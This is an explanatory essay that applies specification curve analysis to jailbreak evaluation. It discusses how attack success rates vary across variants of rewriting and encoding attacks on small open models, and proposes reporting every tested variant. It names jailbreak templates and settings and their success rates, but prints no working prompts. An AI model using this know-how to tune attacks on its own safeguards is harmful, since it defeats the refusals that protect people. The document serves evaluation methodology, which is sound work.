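# Specification Curve Analysis and Jailbreak Evaluation: Averages, Worst Cases and the Attacker's Choice of Variant

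## Jailbreak tests, attack variants and the attack success rate

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get a language model to produce something it would normally refuse, such as instructions for a weapon or text that defames a private person. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classes jailbreaks as direct prompting attacks in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. These attacks work through the text that a user sends to the model. NIST lists their aim as misuse, which means the attacker wants to get around the restrictions on the model's output.

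Researchers and companies run jailbreak tests to find out how well a model's refusals hold. The result is usually a percentage, the attack success rate (ASR), which readers use to rank attacks, models and defences. But most attacks have settings, and the same attack on the same model can score zero with some settings and above 80% with others. Social scientists face a similar problem when a dataset can be analysed in many defensible ways. One of their remedies is the specification curve, which plots the results of all those analyses in order of size.

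### How a test runs

A test begins with a set of requests, each of which is one harmful task that the model should refuse. Many papers call a request a prompt or a behaviour. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), from an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, used 264 requests, 24 for each of eleven kinds of hazard such as violent crime, privacy and defamation. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual range at 100 to 500 and calculates how precise the results from such a set can be. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. A gap of a few percentage points between two attacks may therefore be due to which requests happened to be in the set.

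The evaluator often sends the requests in their plain form first, to get a baseline, and then applies the attack. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, write the steps as functions. An attack T turns a harmful request P into a new prompt T(P), and the target model M returns a response R = M(T(P)). A judge, which may be a person, a classifier or another language model, then marks each attempt as a success or not, recorded as true or false. The judge compares R with the original request P rather than with T(P), because the rewriting may have hidden the harmful aim.

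MLCommons tested twelve attacks this way against eight open-weight systems, whose weights anyone can download. The published results cover only eleven of the attacks because of a limitation in the automated judge. On average, unsafe responses rose from 11.08% for the plain requests to 18.65% under attack, but the systems differed a good deal. The three smaller models lost about 21 percentage points of safety on average, while three of the five larger ones gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. Maple, Yucel and colleagues do not settle why. The larger models may be robust, or they may have failed to understand the rewritten prompts or refused them because they looked like jailbreaks.

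### The table of variants by requests

The attack success rate is the share of requests on which an attack succeeds. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that the name is slightly misleading, because the denominator is the number of requests, not the number of attacks. An attack may try one request dozens of times, and under a common scoring rule one success is enough for the request to count. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) expresses this rule as a formula in which a request counts as a success if any of up to K responses to it passes the judge.

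Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the security firm's safety tests, uses a different convention and reports the chance that a single attempt breaks the model. For requests about chemical weapons, this was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, both released in November 2026. Success rates can also differ greatly depending on whether they are calculated per attempt or per participant. In a public competition that Gray Swan held the same month, 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts broke a model, but 1,179 of the 4,508 participants, about 26%, managed at least one break.

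An attack family is a jailbreak method whose settings are still open. A variant is the method with every setting fixed, including the number of tries per request, so that an evaluator can run and score it. The results of a test can go into a table with a row for each variant and a column for each request, where 1 means success and 0 means failure. Here is an invented example with three variants of one family and five requests, all against the same model.

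| | Request 1 | Request 2 | Request 3 | Request 4 | Request 5 | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variant A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| Variant B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 40% |
| Variant C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| At least one variant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 80% |

Each variant's ASR is the average of its row: 60%, 40% and 0%. The best ASR is the highest of these, 60%. The mean ASR is their average, (60 + 40 + 0) / 3, or about 33%, which is also the share of the fifteen cells that hold a 1. The bottom row shows the union, the requests on which at least one variant succeeds. It contains four of the five requests, or 80%.

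Write x(v, r) for the cell of variant v and request r, and the difference between the best ASR and the union turns out to be one of order:

- best ASR = the maximum over v of the average over r of x(v, r)
- union = the average over r of the maximum over v of x(v, r)

The best ASR is the highest row average. The union is the average of the highest value in each column, so it is always at least as high as the best ASR. The mean ASR can never be higher than the best ASR.

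Row averages alone don't determine the union. If variant B had succeeded on requests 1 and 2 instead of 3 and 4, its ASR would still be 40%, and the best and mean ASR would not change. But the union would fall from 80% to 60%, because B would succeed only on requests where A also succeeded. Calculating the union requires the individual cells, which papers seldom publish. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) make this complaint in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* and want researchers to report the union along with a measure of how far the best ASR lies above the mean.

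### What the settings are, and why papers report one combination

The settings an attacker can adjust depend on the family of attack. Some attacks put worked examples before the request, and the attacker chooses how many. Others wrap the request in one of several templates. Some use a second language model to revise the prompt over a number of rounds, and others disguise the request in an encoding, which can be weaker or stronger.

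Maple, Kumar and Tapwal tested two attack families over grids of such settings. The first grid had nine variants, combining three templates with one, two or three rounds. The second had 36, combining six strengths of encoding with six numbers of examples. Against Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, the ASR ranged from 17% to 69% for the first family and from 0% to 81% for the second. Like any published table, even these grids cover only the variants that someone chose to test. In the first, the number of parallel searches and the model that does the revising stayed fixed, but a real attacker could change both.

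A single variant can also produce different wordings, because an attack run with the same settings can still generate different text each time. Xu and colleagues rate ten of the 34 attacks in their comparison as producing more than 100 versions of a single harmful request.

Despite this, papers tend to emphasize one combination of settings, often the most successful, and later papers take that number as the baseline to beat. This is partly for convenience. Authors often vary a setting or two, but mostly to justify the value they chose. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal give the example of CodeAttack, a 2024 attack family whose paper was more open than most. Its ASR on Claude-2 rose from 24% to 74% when the programming language was changed, and the paper reports results for three ways of encoding the request, but its abstract gives only a single best-case figure.

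The other reason is that some attacks take a lot of computation. Beyer and colleagues count 256,000 forward passes (runs of an input through the network) and 500 backward passes per request for one well-known attack at its default settings. A less demanding attack needs up to 60 responses each from the target, the model that writes the prompts and the judge. At that rate, a grid of 36 variants and 100 requests would take up to 216,000 responses from the target alone. The 36-variant grid on Mistral-7B was feasible because it took one response for each variant of each request, 3,600 in all, and the study left out closed frontier models because of the expense. The most detailed evidence on variants therefore comes from small models, much weaker than the ones most people now use.

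Researchers who report the best of several settings have already run the others, so limited resources don't excuse leaving those results out. Including them takes almost no extra work.

### Who makes which choice

An ASR depends on more than the attack's settings. Nguyen and colleagues describe it as the joint product of the evaluation method, the attack's settings and the target model's configuration. Roughly, a different party chooses each of these.

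The attacker picks the variant. The evaluator picks the requests, the judge and the scoring rule, and these can matter as much as the attack does. In the tests of Nguyen and colleagues, one family averaged 96.0% under a judge that only looked for refusal phrases and 2.7% under a language model with detailed scoring instructions. The developer decides how to train the model and what to put around it, including the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's text) and any filters on prompts or responses. Beyer and colleagues measured an ASR of 77% for one attack on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, with the system prompt that Meta recommends, and 47% with no system prompt. Other reasonable set-ups that kept a system prompt gave between 71% and 85%.

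In practice the roles overlap. Beyer and colleagues were evaluators, but they chose the system prompt for a model they had downloaded, a decision normally made by whoever deploys it. Roles also overlap in the safety index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026). The benchmarking firm tests proprietary models through their makers' own services, with whatever protections the makers run there, and tests open-weight models on local machines without safety classifiers. The proprietary scores therefore measure a model together with any protections around it, while the open-weight scores measure the model alone. The firm wants to simulate what a motivated actor could do, which is a fair reason to leave out the classifiers, since an attacker who has the weights can choose whether to run one.

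Evaluators settle who controls what by writing a threat model, which states who the attacker is and what aims, knowledge and resources the attacker has. Chouldechova and colleagues divide it into a criterion of success, a distribution over the requests that matter, and the conditions under which the attacker works. The MLCommons benchmark assumes an attacker who controls only the prompt, sends one message and cannot see the model's weights or system prompt. Its evaluators ran a fixed list of attacks, chosen to represent each category rather than cover every variant.

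FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) considers a different attacker, one with money to spend. FAR.AI tested four frontier models to find how much it would cost to jailbreak each one reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It could reliably jailbreak Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the attacks. This measure assumes that the attacker is looking for an attack that works, so failed attempts matter only because they add to the cost.

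The analogy with specification curves fits an evaluator's choices better than an attacker's. Specification curve analysis treats the choice among equally defensible analyses as arbitrary, so a reader does better to look at the whole spread of results. An evaluator choosing between two decent judges is in much the same position. But an attacker's choice of prompt is not arbitrary, because the attackers in the threat model of Xu and colleagues can read the model's refusals, change the prompt and try again, and they want the most general success for the least effort.

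In the invented table, someone who picks a variant and a request at random succeeds 33% of the time. Someone who knows that variant A is the strongest succeeds on 60% of the requests, and someone who can try all three variants on every request succeeds on 80%. The spread across rows is real in all three cases, but it is unclear whether the 33% average describes a danger that anyone faces or only the variants the evaluator happened to run.

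## Specification curve analysis and the conditions it depends on

A social scientist who uses a dataset to test a hypothesis has to decide which observations to leave out, how to measure each variable, what to control for and which statistical model to fit. A specification is one complete set of these choices. Different specifications can give different results from the same data, and a paper typically reports between one and twenty specifications.

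Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015) observe in *Specification Curve* that the choices researchers make when analyzing data are often at once defensible, arbitrary and motivated. A choice is defensible if a competent colleague could accept it, arbitrary if another option would have served just as well, and motivated because the researcher usually wants a publishable result. Arbitrary choices make results vary more than the reported margins of error suggest, and the wish to publish also biases those results in a particular direction.

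One remedy is preregistration, in which researchers write down their analysis before seeing the data. This stops them from picking a specification by its result, but the choice is as arbitrary as before. If two equally good specifications lead to opposite conclusions, a researcher who preregisters one of them has committed to a conclusion blindly. Simonsohn and colleagues would rather run both, along with every other specification the researcher considers reasonable.

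### The three steps

The procedure begins with a list. The researcher writes down every decision needed to get from the hypothesis to a statistical test, then the reasonable options for each decision, then all the combinations of options. For Simonsohn and colleagues, a specification is reasonable if it meets three criteria:

- it is consistent with the theory under test
- the researcher expects it to be statistically valid
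- it is not redundant with another specification in the set

Their example of redundancy is the choice of constant to add to a variable before taking its logarithm. Some researchers add 1 and others might add 1.1, but this hardly makes a difference, so only one of the two belongs in the set.

The criteria leave a lot to judgement, and Simonsohn and colleagues think they should, because only an expert can tell which analyses are valid. Experts differ, though, and the method can separate two sources of their disagreement. Sometimes two researchers accept nearly the same specifications but reach opposite conclusions because each reported a different handful. Publishing the full set resolves that dispute. At other times they accept different specifications because they hold different theories or distrust each other's statistical methods. In that case they need better theory, since more analysis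 of the same data won't help.

The researcher then runs all the specifications and plots the results. The upper panel of a specification curve shows the estimates from smallest to largest. Below each estimate, a column of marks shows which option it used for each decision, so a reader can see whether, for example, the low estimates all come from one way of treating outliers. If there are too many specifications to run, a random sample of a few thousand is enough. Finally, the researcher tests whether the results as a whole would be surprising if the effect did not exist.

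### The hurricane names

The main example is a 2014 study by Kiju Jung and colleagues, who reported that hurricanes with more feminine names cause more deaths. They attributed this to people finding these names less threatening and taking fewer precautions. They first ran the analysis with Katrina (1,833 deaths) and Audrey (416 deaths) included, then excluded both because the model fitted poorly, which left 92 hurricanes.

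The journal, *PNAS*, later published four critical letters, and the critics disagreed with one another. One wanted to add a term combining a storm's intensity with the damage it caused, while another thought damage should not be in the model at all.

Simonsohn and colleagues identified five decisions in the study and looked for alternatives that seemed just as reasonable.

| Decision | Original choice | Alternatives | Number of options |
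|---|---|---|---|
| Which storms to leave out | The two deadliest | None, or only the deadliest; also up to three storms with extreme damage | 12 |
| How to measure femininity | Ratings from 1 to 11 | Male or female | 2 |
| Which regression model to fit | Negative binomial, a model for counts | Ordinary least squares on the logarithm of deaths | 2 |
| What form the effect takes | Grows with damage in dollars and with low air pressure | Grows with other measures of a storm's strength, or is the same for all storms; damage as a logarithm | 12 |
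| Whether to control for time | No | Year, or a break in 1979, each combined with damage | 3 |

Multiplying the options gives 12 × 2 × 2 × 12 × 3 = 1,728 specifications. The version published in 2020, *Specification curve analysis* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson), keeps the same five decisions. Its supplement lists only six ways of leaving out storms, which would halve the total. But *IPMAN* (Linde, Sun and Chan, 2026), a paper on how to plot such results, reuses the published data and lists three rules for leaving out the deadliest storms and four for the most damaging ones. Combining these gives twelve options, which brings the total back to 1,728.

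Each specification estimates how many more people die when a hurricane has a feminine name rather than a masculine one. The estimates run from about −1 to +12 deaths, with a median of 1.63. Nearly all of them, 1,704, are in the direction Jung and colleagues predicted. But only 37 are statistically significant at the usual 5% level, meaning a result at least this strong would occur less than 5% of the time if names made no difference. Hall, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Tasks and Visualizations in Multiverse Analysis Reports*, give the same range and the same 37 significant estimates from a 2019 draft, but they call 1.63 the mean.

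The lower panel of the curve shows that the negative estimates at one extreme require an unusual combination of choices, including least squares, the logarithm of damage and no control for year. Someone who wanted to show that masculine names are deadlier could find about two dozen specifications to report, but anyone who saw the whole curve could tell that those specifications were unusual.

The curve also lets readers see that the finding is fragile without deciding who was right about damage in the *PNAS* dispute. Even with the original study's storms and treatment of damage, changing almost any other choice makes the effect lose its significance. Simonsohn and colleagues remark that the journal could have published nearly 1,700 letters with specifications in which the effect disappears, and 37 replies with specifications in which it holds.

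### Testing the whole curve

All 1,728 estimates come from the same hurricanes, and many of the specifications differ only in a detail, so if chance pushes one estimate above zero, it will push most of the others up too. In the extreme case, where every specification was the same regression, any dataset would give all positive or all negative estimates. The fact that 1,704 estimates fall on the same side of zero is therefore weaker support for the original claim than it may look, and formulas for combining independent results don't work here.

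Simonsohn and colleagues use a permutation test instead. They shuffle the column of names, so that each storm keeps its deaths, damage, wind speed and year but gets another storm's name. Any link between names and deaths in the shuffled data is then due to chance. They do this 500 times and run all 1,728 specifications on each shuffled dataset to get a full curve, which takes 864,000 regressions in total. The 500 curves show what to expect if names have no effect.

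The test compares the real curve with the shuffled ones on three measures: the median estimate, the share of estimates with the more common sign, and the share that have this sign and are also significant. For each measure, the p-value is the proportion of shuffled datasets with a result at least as extreme as the real one. For example, the real data gave 37 significant estimates, and 425 of the 500 shuffled datasets gave at least that many, so p = 425/500 = .85. The 37 significant estimates are therefore no evidence for the original claim. If each regression had exactly a 5% chance of a false alarm, the average number of significant estimates would be about 86.

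They also applied the method to a 2004 field experiment in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers fictitious résumés under randomly assigned names, some of them distinctively Black. Two regression models, three samples and fifteen definitions of a good résumé gave 90 specifications for each of the study's two findings.

| Finding | Median estimate | Estimates with the predicted sign | Also significant |
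|---|---|---|---|
| Feminine hurricane names, more deaths | 1.63 more deaths (p = .459) | 1,704 of 1,728 (p = .156) | 37 of 1,728 (p = .850) |
| Black names, fewer callbacks | 3.1 percentage points fewer (p < .002) | 90 of 90 (p = .125) | 85 of 90 (p < .002) |
| Black names, less benefit from a better résumé | 2.0 percentage points less (p = .030) | 79 of 90 (p = .13) | 13 of 90 (p = .162) |

Simonsohn and colleagues call the finding on callbacks robust, the one on résumé quality weak and the one on hurricanes not robust at all. The callback row also shows how little a count of signs can mean. All 90 estimates have the predicted sign, and yet p is .125, because about a quarter of the shuffled datasets also produced 90 estimates with the same sign. (The calculation counts ties as half.)

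The permutation test assumes exchangeability, which here means that any storm could have received any name. This is true by design in the résumé experiment but less certain for the hurricanes. The 2020 supplement mentions that before 1979 the names were all of one gender, so a storm in 1960 could not have received every name on the list. Shuffling names between storms before and after the change mixes two periods that may differ in other ways, such as how much warning people got. This would be a bigger concern if the test had found an effect.

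Without random assignment, researchers can use bootstrapping, which creates new datasets by resampling the original one. Simonsohn and colleagues tried this in a simulation with no real effect, using a regression model that was wrong for the data. Each regression gave a false positive more than 40% of the time, but the false positive rate for joint tests of the whole curve stayed at or just above 5%. Flawed specifications therefore don't necessarily cause false positives in the joint tests, though they can still hide a real effect.

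### Bounds, distributions and multiverses

Economists were comparing results across large numbers of regressions well before this. In 1983 Edward Leamer proposed extreme bounds analysis, which runs a regression for every combination of control variables and finds the smallest and largest estimates. As Simonsohn and colleagues describe it, a relationship counts as robust only if it is significant in every regression. The callback result would fail this severe standard because 5 of its 90 specifications missed significance, even though none of the shuffled datasets matched it.

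In his 1997 paper "I Just Ran Two Million Regressions", Xavier Sala-i-Martin replaced the bounds with a summary of the whole distribution. He took a weighted average of the test results from all the models and checked whether it was significant. A single odd regression can no longer determine the answer, but unlike the bounds, the answer depends on the weights and on how many regressions of each kind are in the set.

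Leamer and Sala-i-Martin varied only the control variables, whereas a specification curve covers every decision about how to measure and model the effect. The curve also shows which choices produced each estimate. According to Linde and colleagues, Leamer showed no interest in how specific specifications lead to specific estimates in his original article.

Sara Steegen and colleagues introduced the term multiverse analysis in 2016 for running an analysis on all the datasets that result from different reasonable ways of processing the raw data. They reanalysed a study of how women's fertility and relationship status relate to outcomes such as political attitudes, using between 120 and 210 specifications. Many writers now use multiverse analysis to mean the whole group of methods, including specification curves. Simonsohn and colleagues want a joint test, whereas Steegen and colleagues, as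 quoted by Linde and colleagues, wrote that their analysis "does not produce a single value summarizing the evidential value of the data". However, the 2016 paper also suggested ways to get a single value, such as averaging the p-values.

The difference has a lot to do with purpose. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?* (2026), describe the original multiverse as mainly a tool for criticism. Gelman co-wrote the 2016 paper, and he and his colleagues had gone through earlier publications by the fertility study's team to see how else that team might plausibly have processed its data. A set of specifications built this way can show that a published result was one of many possible ones. But the set is not a balanced sample of good analyses, so its average would reflect one team's habits more than the facts about fertility.

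### Choices that are not equal

Any average over specifications treats them as equally good. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, found that researchers rarely explain why they consider their options interchangeable. Options can differ in how well they measure something, which effect they estimate and how precise the estimate is. Del Giudice and Gangestad would put options in the same set only with good reason to think these differences are negligible. If one option is clearly better, researchers should use it and drop the rest. If nobody knows which is better, researchers should run separate analyses and treat them as exploratory.

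Treating unequal options as equally good has serious consequences because the number of combinations grows quickly. Five decisions with two options each give 32 specifications. If one option is better for each decision, only one specification in 32, about 3%, makes all the right choices. With three options per decision, the share falls to 0.4%. The median then mostly describes analyses that nobody should have run because they include at least one worse choice.

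Del Giudice and Gangestad show this by simulating 300 patients in whom inflammation had a true direct effect of 0.20 on depression, on a standardized scale. They combined 19 ways of measuring inflammation from four blood markers, 16 combinations of control variables and four rules for outliers into 1,216 specifications, without asking which ones made sense. The median estimate was 0.01. Only 27% of the estimates were significant, and some of those had the wrong sign.

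Much of the trouble came from controlling for fatigue, which half of the specifications did. In the simulation, both inflammation and depression cause fatigue. Among people who are equally tired, those with little inflammation tend to be more depressed, because something else has to account for their tiredness. Controlling for fatigue therefore creates a negative link between inflammation and depression, which cancels out the real positive one.

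When Del Giudice and Gangestad kept only the choices they could justify, six specifications remained, with estimates between 0.14 and 0.16. These are slightly below 0.20 because the blood markers measure inflammation imperfectly. But the six specifications assume that fatigue results from depression. If fatigue is instead one of its causes, researchers who want the direct effect should control for it, and six specifications that did so gave estimates between −0.04 and 0.01. Careful selection narrowed the dispute to whether fatigue is a cause or a result of depression. A researcher who had not written the simulation would still have to answer that question, and could not do so from the data.

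The same problem has arisen with real data, in research on whether digital technology is bad for teenagers' well-being. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski used specification curves to study the question and concluded that any association was small. Their set included more than 15,000 measures of well-being that used only one or a few questions from longer questionnaires. Del Giudice and Gangestad estimate the reliability of a single question from one 25-item questionnaire at about .14, compared with .80 for the whole questionnaire. Unreliable measures make associations look weaker than they are. Jean Twenge and colleagues, who disagreed about what the curve should include, later ran their own on the same datasets, looked specifically at girls and social media, and found a substantial negative association.

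The largest dispute so far concerns a 2025 study by Michael Ganslmeier and Tim Vlandas, who ran 3.6 billion specifications on questions from political science. They counted how many estimates were significant and in which direction, and concluded that findings in the field are not very robust. Katrin Auspurg replied that many of the specifications were poorly justified and that some violated the assumptions of regression analysis. When she chose a clear target and removed the models that did not fit it, the estimates became more stable. In their rejoinder, Ganslmeier and Vlandas wrote that the method helps researchers find which assumptions matter most. That is a reasonable use of the method, but it is a more modest claim than their original conclusion about the field.

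Rohrer and colleagues see the same fault in this study and in projects where many teams analyse one dataset. The analyses do not all have the same estimand, the exact quantity that a measurement is supposed to estimate. Different questions need not have the same answer, so the spread of results reflects uncertainty about which question is being asked as well as uncertainty about the answer. They make an exception for critics of a field whose researchers switch between estimands without noticing. Such a critic can fairly include all of the estimands to show how much freedom this gives researchers.

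The hurricane curve is open to this objection too. Some of its specifications estimate a single effect for all storms, and others estimate an effect that grows with the storm's strength. Simonsohn and colleagues put them all on one scale by calculating the additional deaths for a storm with average characteristics. This makes the numbers comparable, but the specifications may still address different questions. In a 2018 draft, which Del Giudice and Gangestad quote, Simonsohn and colleagues themselves warned that analyses with and without certain control variables are "different answers to different questions".

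### Reading the spread as probability or possibility

Even if all the specifications are justified and have the same estimand, the share of them that give a result is not the probability that the result is right. Hall and colleagues call this confusion the illusion of probability. About 99% of the hurricane specifications gave a positive estimate, but that does not make it 99% likely that feminine names cause more deaths. Simonsohn and colleagues chose the specifications rather than drawing them at random from a population of analyses, so the percentage depends on how many options they listed for each decision.

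Suppose there are two ways to handle outliers, and one gives an estimate of 0 while the other gives 2, so the average is 1. If an analyst adds two more versions of the second method and each also gives 2, the average rises to 1.5, although nobody has learned anything new. The rule against redundant specifications is meant to prevent this, but it is hard to apply when options are similar but not identical.

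Hall and colleagues prefer to read the spread as a set of possible answers, which includes any result that occurs in even one specification, however often it occurs. In the small example, the possible answers are 0 and 2 both before and after the analyst adds the extra versions. For the hurricanes, they run from one death fewer to twelve deaths more. Saraceno and Calcagnì (2026), in *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis*, take a similar approach. They treat the set of specifications as fixed, do not read frequencies as probabilities, and give the difference between the largest and smallest estimates as a first measure of spread.

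This reading shares a weakness with Leamer's bounds. As Rohrer and colleagues point out, a single bad specification can widen the range by any amount, so every specification has to be sound. Even a sound range can confirm very little if it runs from −1 to +12. Rohrer and colleagues add that readers will rarely find the possibility reading attractive, because journals and their audiences like results that confirm something.

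The permutation test avoids the illusion of probability in a different way, by deriving its probability from shuffling the names rather than from counting specifications. The shuffled curves contain the same redundant and overlapping specifications as the real one, so the test accounts for them. It measures how surprising the real curve would be if there were no effect, but it does not make the median the best estimate of the effect's size.

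### When a summary over specifications is justified

The method and the objections to it imply four conditions for treating a mean or median over specifications as an estimate of a real quantity. Simonsohn and colleagues don't list them in this form, but their argument depends on all four.

All the specifications must have the same estimand, because averaging estimates of different quantities doesn't give an estimate of any one of them. Saraceno and Calcagnì therefore require a common target, or at least comparable ones, before measuring how far apart two specifications are.

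There must also be no good reason to prefer one option to another, since otherwise it is unfair to weight them equally. In the inflammation example, all 1,216 specifications were supposed to estimate the same effect, but the median was still close to zero because most of them estimated it badly.

The researcher also has to fix the set of specifications without regard to the results. Simonsohn and colleagues suggest preregistering the whole curve, and note that it is harder, though still possible, to cheat unnoticed with a family of analyses than with a single one. Rohrer and colleagues warn that researchers may decide which options are equivalent after seeing which ones support their conclusion, or may leave out a multiverse analysis that turned out badly. Choosing a set for convenience does less harm. Simonsohn and colleagues, for example, could have more than doubled their sample by including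 tropical storms, but left them out because most papers can't easily add data in this way.

The last condition is that the person who would otherwise pick a single specification would do so out of bias, which a good summary should remove. Preferring the 37 significant specifications because they are significant adds no information about hurricanes, so they should get no more weight than the other 1,691. Equal weighting would be wrong if the researcher preferred a specification because it measured femininity better. It would also be wrong if the choice helped cause the outcome being summarised, as it may when an attacker picks the variant that works.

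## The proposal to report attack success across all tested variants

In May 2026 Maple, Kumar and Tapwal proposed a reporting standard for jailbreak attacks with adjustable settings. They want papers to list every variant tested and give the ASR of each, along with the best and mean ASR and two new measures, the Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM) and union coverage. This resembles the first steps of specification curve analysis, but they don't cite that method or any other kind of multiverse analysis. They present the idea as an addition to earlier criticism of ASR, which dealt with unreliable judges and with conditions such as the target model's size and system prompt.

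### The two formulas

VSM expresses the gap between the best and the mean ASR as a share of the best:

VSM = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR

The VSM is 0 if all variants do equally well and close to 1 if only one of many works. The invented example with variants A, B and C had a best ASR of 60% and a mean of about 33%, so its VSM is 0.44.

Rearranging the formula gives mean ASR = best ASR × (1 − VSM), so with a VSM of 0.8, the average variant is a fifth as successful as the best one. VSM doesn't measure how successful either of them is, since a best ASR of 80% with a mean of 16% has the same VSM as a best of 10% with a mean of 2%. The highest possible VSM rises with the number of variants. If only one of n variants works at all, the mean is the best ASR divided by n, and VSM is 1 − 1/n, which is 0.89 for nine variants and 0.97 for 36.

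Union coverage (UC) is their name for the union, which was the bottom row of the invented table:

UC = |⋃ S(v)| / |P|

Here S(v) is the set of requests on which variant v succeeds, the union is over all tested variants, and P is the full set of requests. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal use the difference between the best ASR and union coverage to measure how much a headline figure understates the threat.

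They also ask for the mean to come with an explicit distribution over variants, so that readers know how much weight each variant gets. In their own case studies, they weight all variants equally.

### Nine variants of a rewriting attack

Both case studies use the same 100 requests, sampled from HarmBench, a public set of 400, in proportion to its seven categories of harm. HarmBench's classifier judges the responses.

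In the first study, a second language model rewrites each request over one, two or three rounds, taking account of the target's responses. It works from one of three templates, so there are nine combinations of template and number of rounds, each a variant. The targets are Mistral-7B and Qwen3-0.6B, a much smaller model from Alibaba.

| Template | Mistral-7B, 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | Qwen3-0.6B, 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds |
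|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 19% | 42% | 53% | 28% | 53% | 61% |
| Logical appeal | 17% | 31% | 55% | 31% | 56% | 64% |
| Authority | 24% | 47% | 69% | 35% | 61% | 75% |
| At least one of the three | 48% | 75% | 88% | 66% | 88% | 93% |

The authority template with three rounds is the best variant on both models, with an attack success rate of 69% on Mistral-7B and 75% on Qwen3-0.6B. The means over all nine variants are 39.7% and 51.6%, which gives a VSM of 0.425 for Mistral-7B and 0.312 for Qwen3-0.6B. More rounds raise the success rate of every template, but by different amounts. On Mistral-7B, role-play is 11 percentage points ahead of logical appeal after two rounds and 2 points behind after three.

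Union coverage is 88% on Mistral-7B and 93% on Qwen3-0.6B. For 19 of the 100 requests on Mistral-7B, the best variant failed but at least one other succeeded. The gap is wider with a single round, where the best template succeeds on 24% of requests and at least one of the three succeeds on 48%.

The union of all nine variants is no larger than the union of the three longest, so the shorter variants succeeded on no request that the longer ones missed. This makes sense if a three-round attack passes through the same first two rounds. Including the shorter variants lowers the mean and therefore raises VSM.

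### Thirty-six variants of an encoding attack

The second attack shows worked examples of an encoding to the target and then sends the request in encoded form. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal varied how many of the 26 letters the encoding leaves unchanged (0, 5, 10, 13, 18 or 26) and how many examples the target sees (1, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10). They added a third target, Llama-3.1-8B, which they consider the most strongly aligned of the three.

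| Target model | Best ASR | Mean ASR | VSM | Union coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 0.864 | 85% |
| Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 0.803 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 2.7% | 0.842 | 43% |

Every model had some variants that never succeeded. On Mistral-7B the best ASR is five times the mean, yet each of the 100 requests fell to at least one variant. A reader who saw only the best ASR for Llama-3.1-8B might think it fairly safe from this attack, although 43 requests fell to one variant or another. (Some of them may have fallen because 36 variants also mean 36 attempts.)

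The three VSMs are close together even though the best ASR on Mistral-7B is nearly five times that on Llama-3.1-8B. VSM measures how uneven an attack's results are, so it can't be used to distinguish a robust model from a weak one.

### The specification curve for Mistral-7B

Maple, Kumar and Tapwal's graph shows how coverage grows as they add variants to the best one. Their grid of results contains everything needed to draw a specification curve, with the ASRs plotted in order of size and the settings underneath, but they did not draw one. The table below gives the curve for Mistral-7B from its lowest point to its highest.

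| Position on the curve | ASR | Letters left unchanged | Examples shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 15 | 0% | 0, 5 or 10 | Two or more |
| 16 to 20 | 1% to 2% | 13 | Two or more |
| 21 to 26 | 12% to 15% | 18, and one variant with 13 | Two or more with 18, one with 13 |
| 27 to 30 | 17% to 28% | 0, 5, 10 or 18 | One |
| 31 to 36 | 49% to 81% | 26 | Any number |

The curve is flat at zero for fifteen variants, rises in small steps to 28%, and then jumps to 49%. The last five variants reach 51%, 63%, 70%, 80% and 81%, the best ASR. The median is 2%, but the mean is 15.9% because the top six variants account for more than two thirds of all successes. Only ten of the 36 variants exceed the mean.

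The lower panel of the curve would show that the top six variants all leave the 26 letters unchanged. Under the study's definition, this setting applies no encoding, so the target reads the request in ordinary text after some examples. The headline figure of 81% for an encoding attack therefore comes from a variant without encoding. Maple and his co-authors define the setting in a caption but don't mention this consequence. They also don't report an ASR for the plain requests without the examples, so it is unclear how often Mistral-7B would have complied anyway.

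Without these six variants, the best ASR falls from 81% to 28% on Mistral-7B, from 52% to 4% on Qwen3-0.6B and from 17% to 8% on Llama-3.1-8B. VSM barely changes, at 0.79, 0.85 and 0.85. A reader could not have noticed the problem from the summary measures alone, but can easily find it in the full grid.

The share of union coverage that the six variants account for differs by model. They reach 95 of the 100 requests on Mistral-7B and 83 of the 85 that fell on Qwen3-0.6B. On Llama-3.1-8B they reach only 31 of 43, and the other 12 fell only to variants that changed some letters.

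Simonsohn and colleagues would include a specification in the curve only if it is consistent with the theory being tested. A variant that encodes nothing is a poor test of an encoding attack but a useful control for measuring what the encoding adds. On Mistral-7B and Qwen3-0.6B, the encoding reduced the attack's success. Every variant that changed some letters did worse than the one that changed none, regardless of the number of examples.

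This may be because the models were too weak to follow the code. The MLCommons benchmark paper, which also has Maple as lead author, describes a capability threshold for attacks of this kind. Below the threshold, a model gives a harmless answer only because it doesn't understand the prompt. Above it, the attack works unless safety training has covered the disguised form. The same 36 variants could therefore produce a very different curve on a stronger model, with the encoded variants nearer the top.

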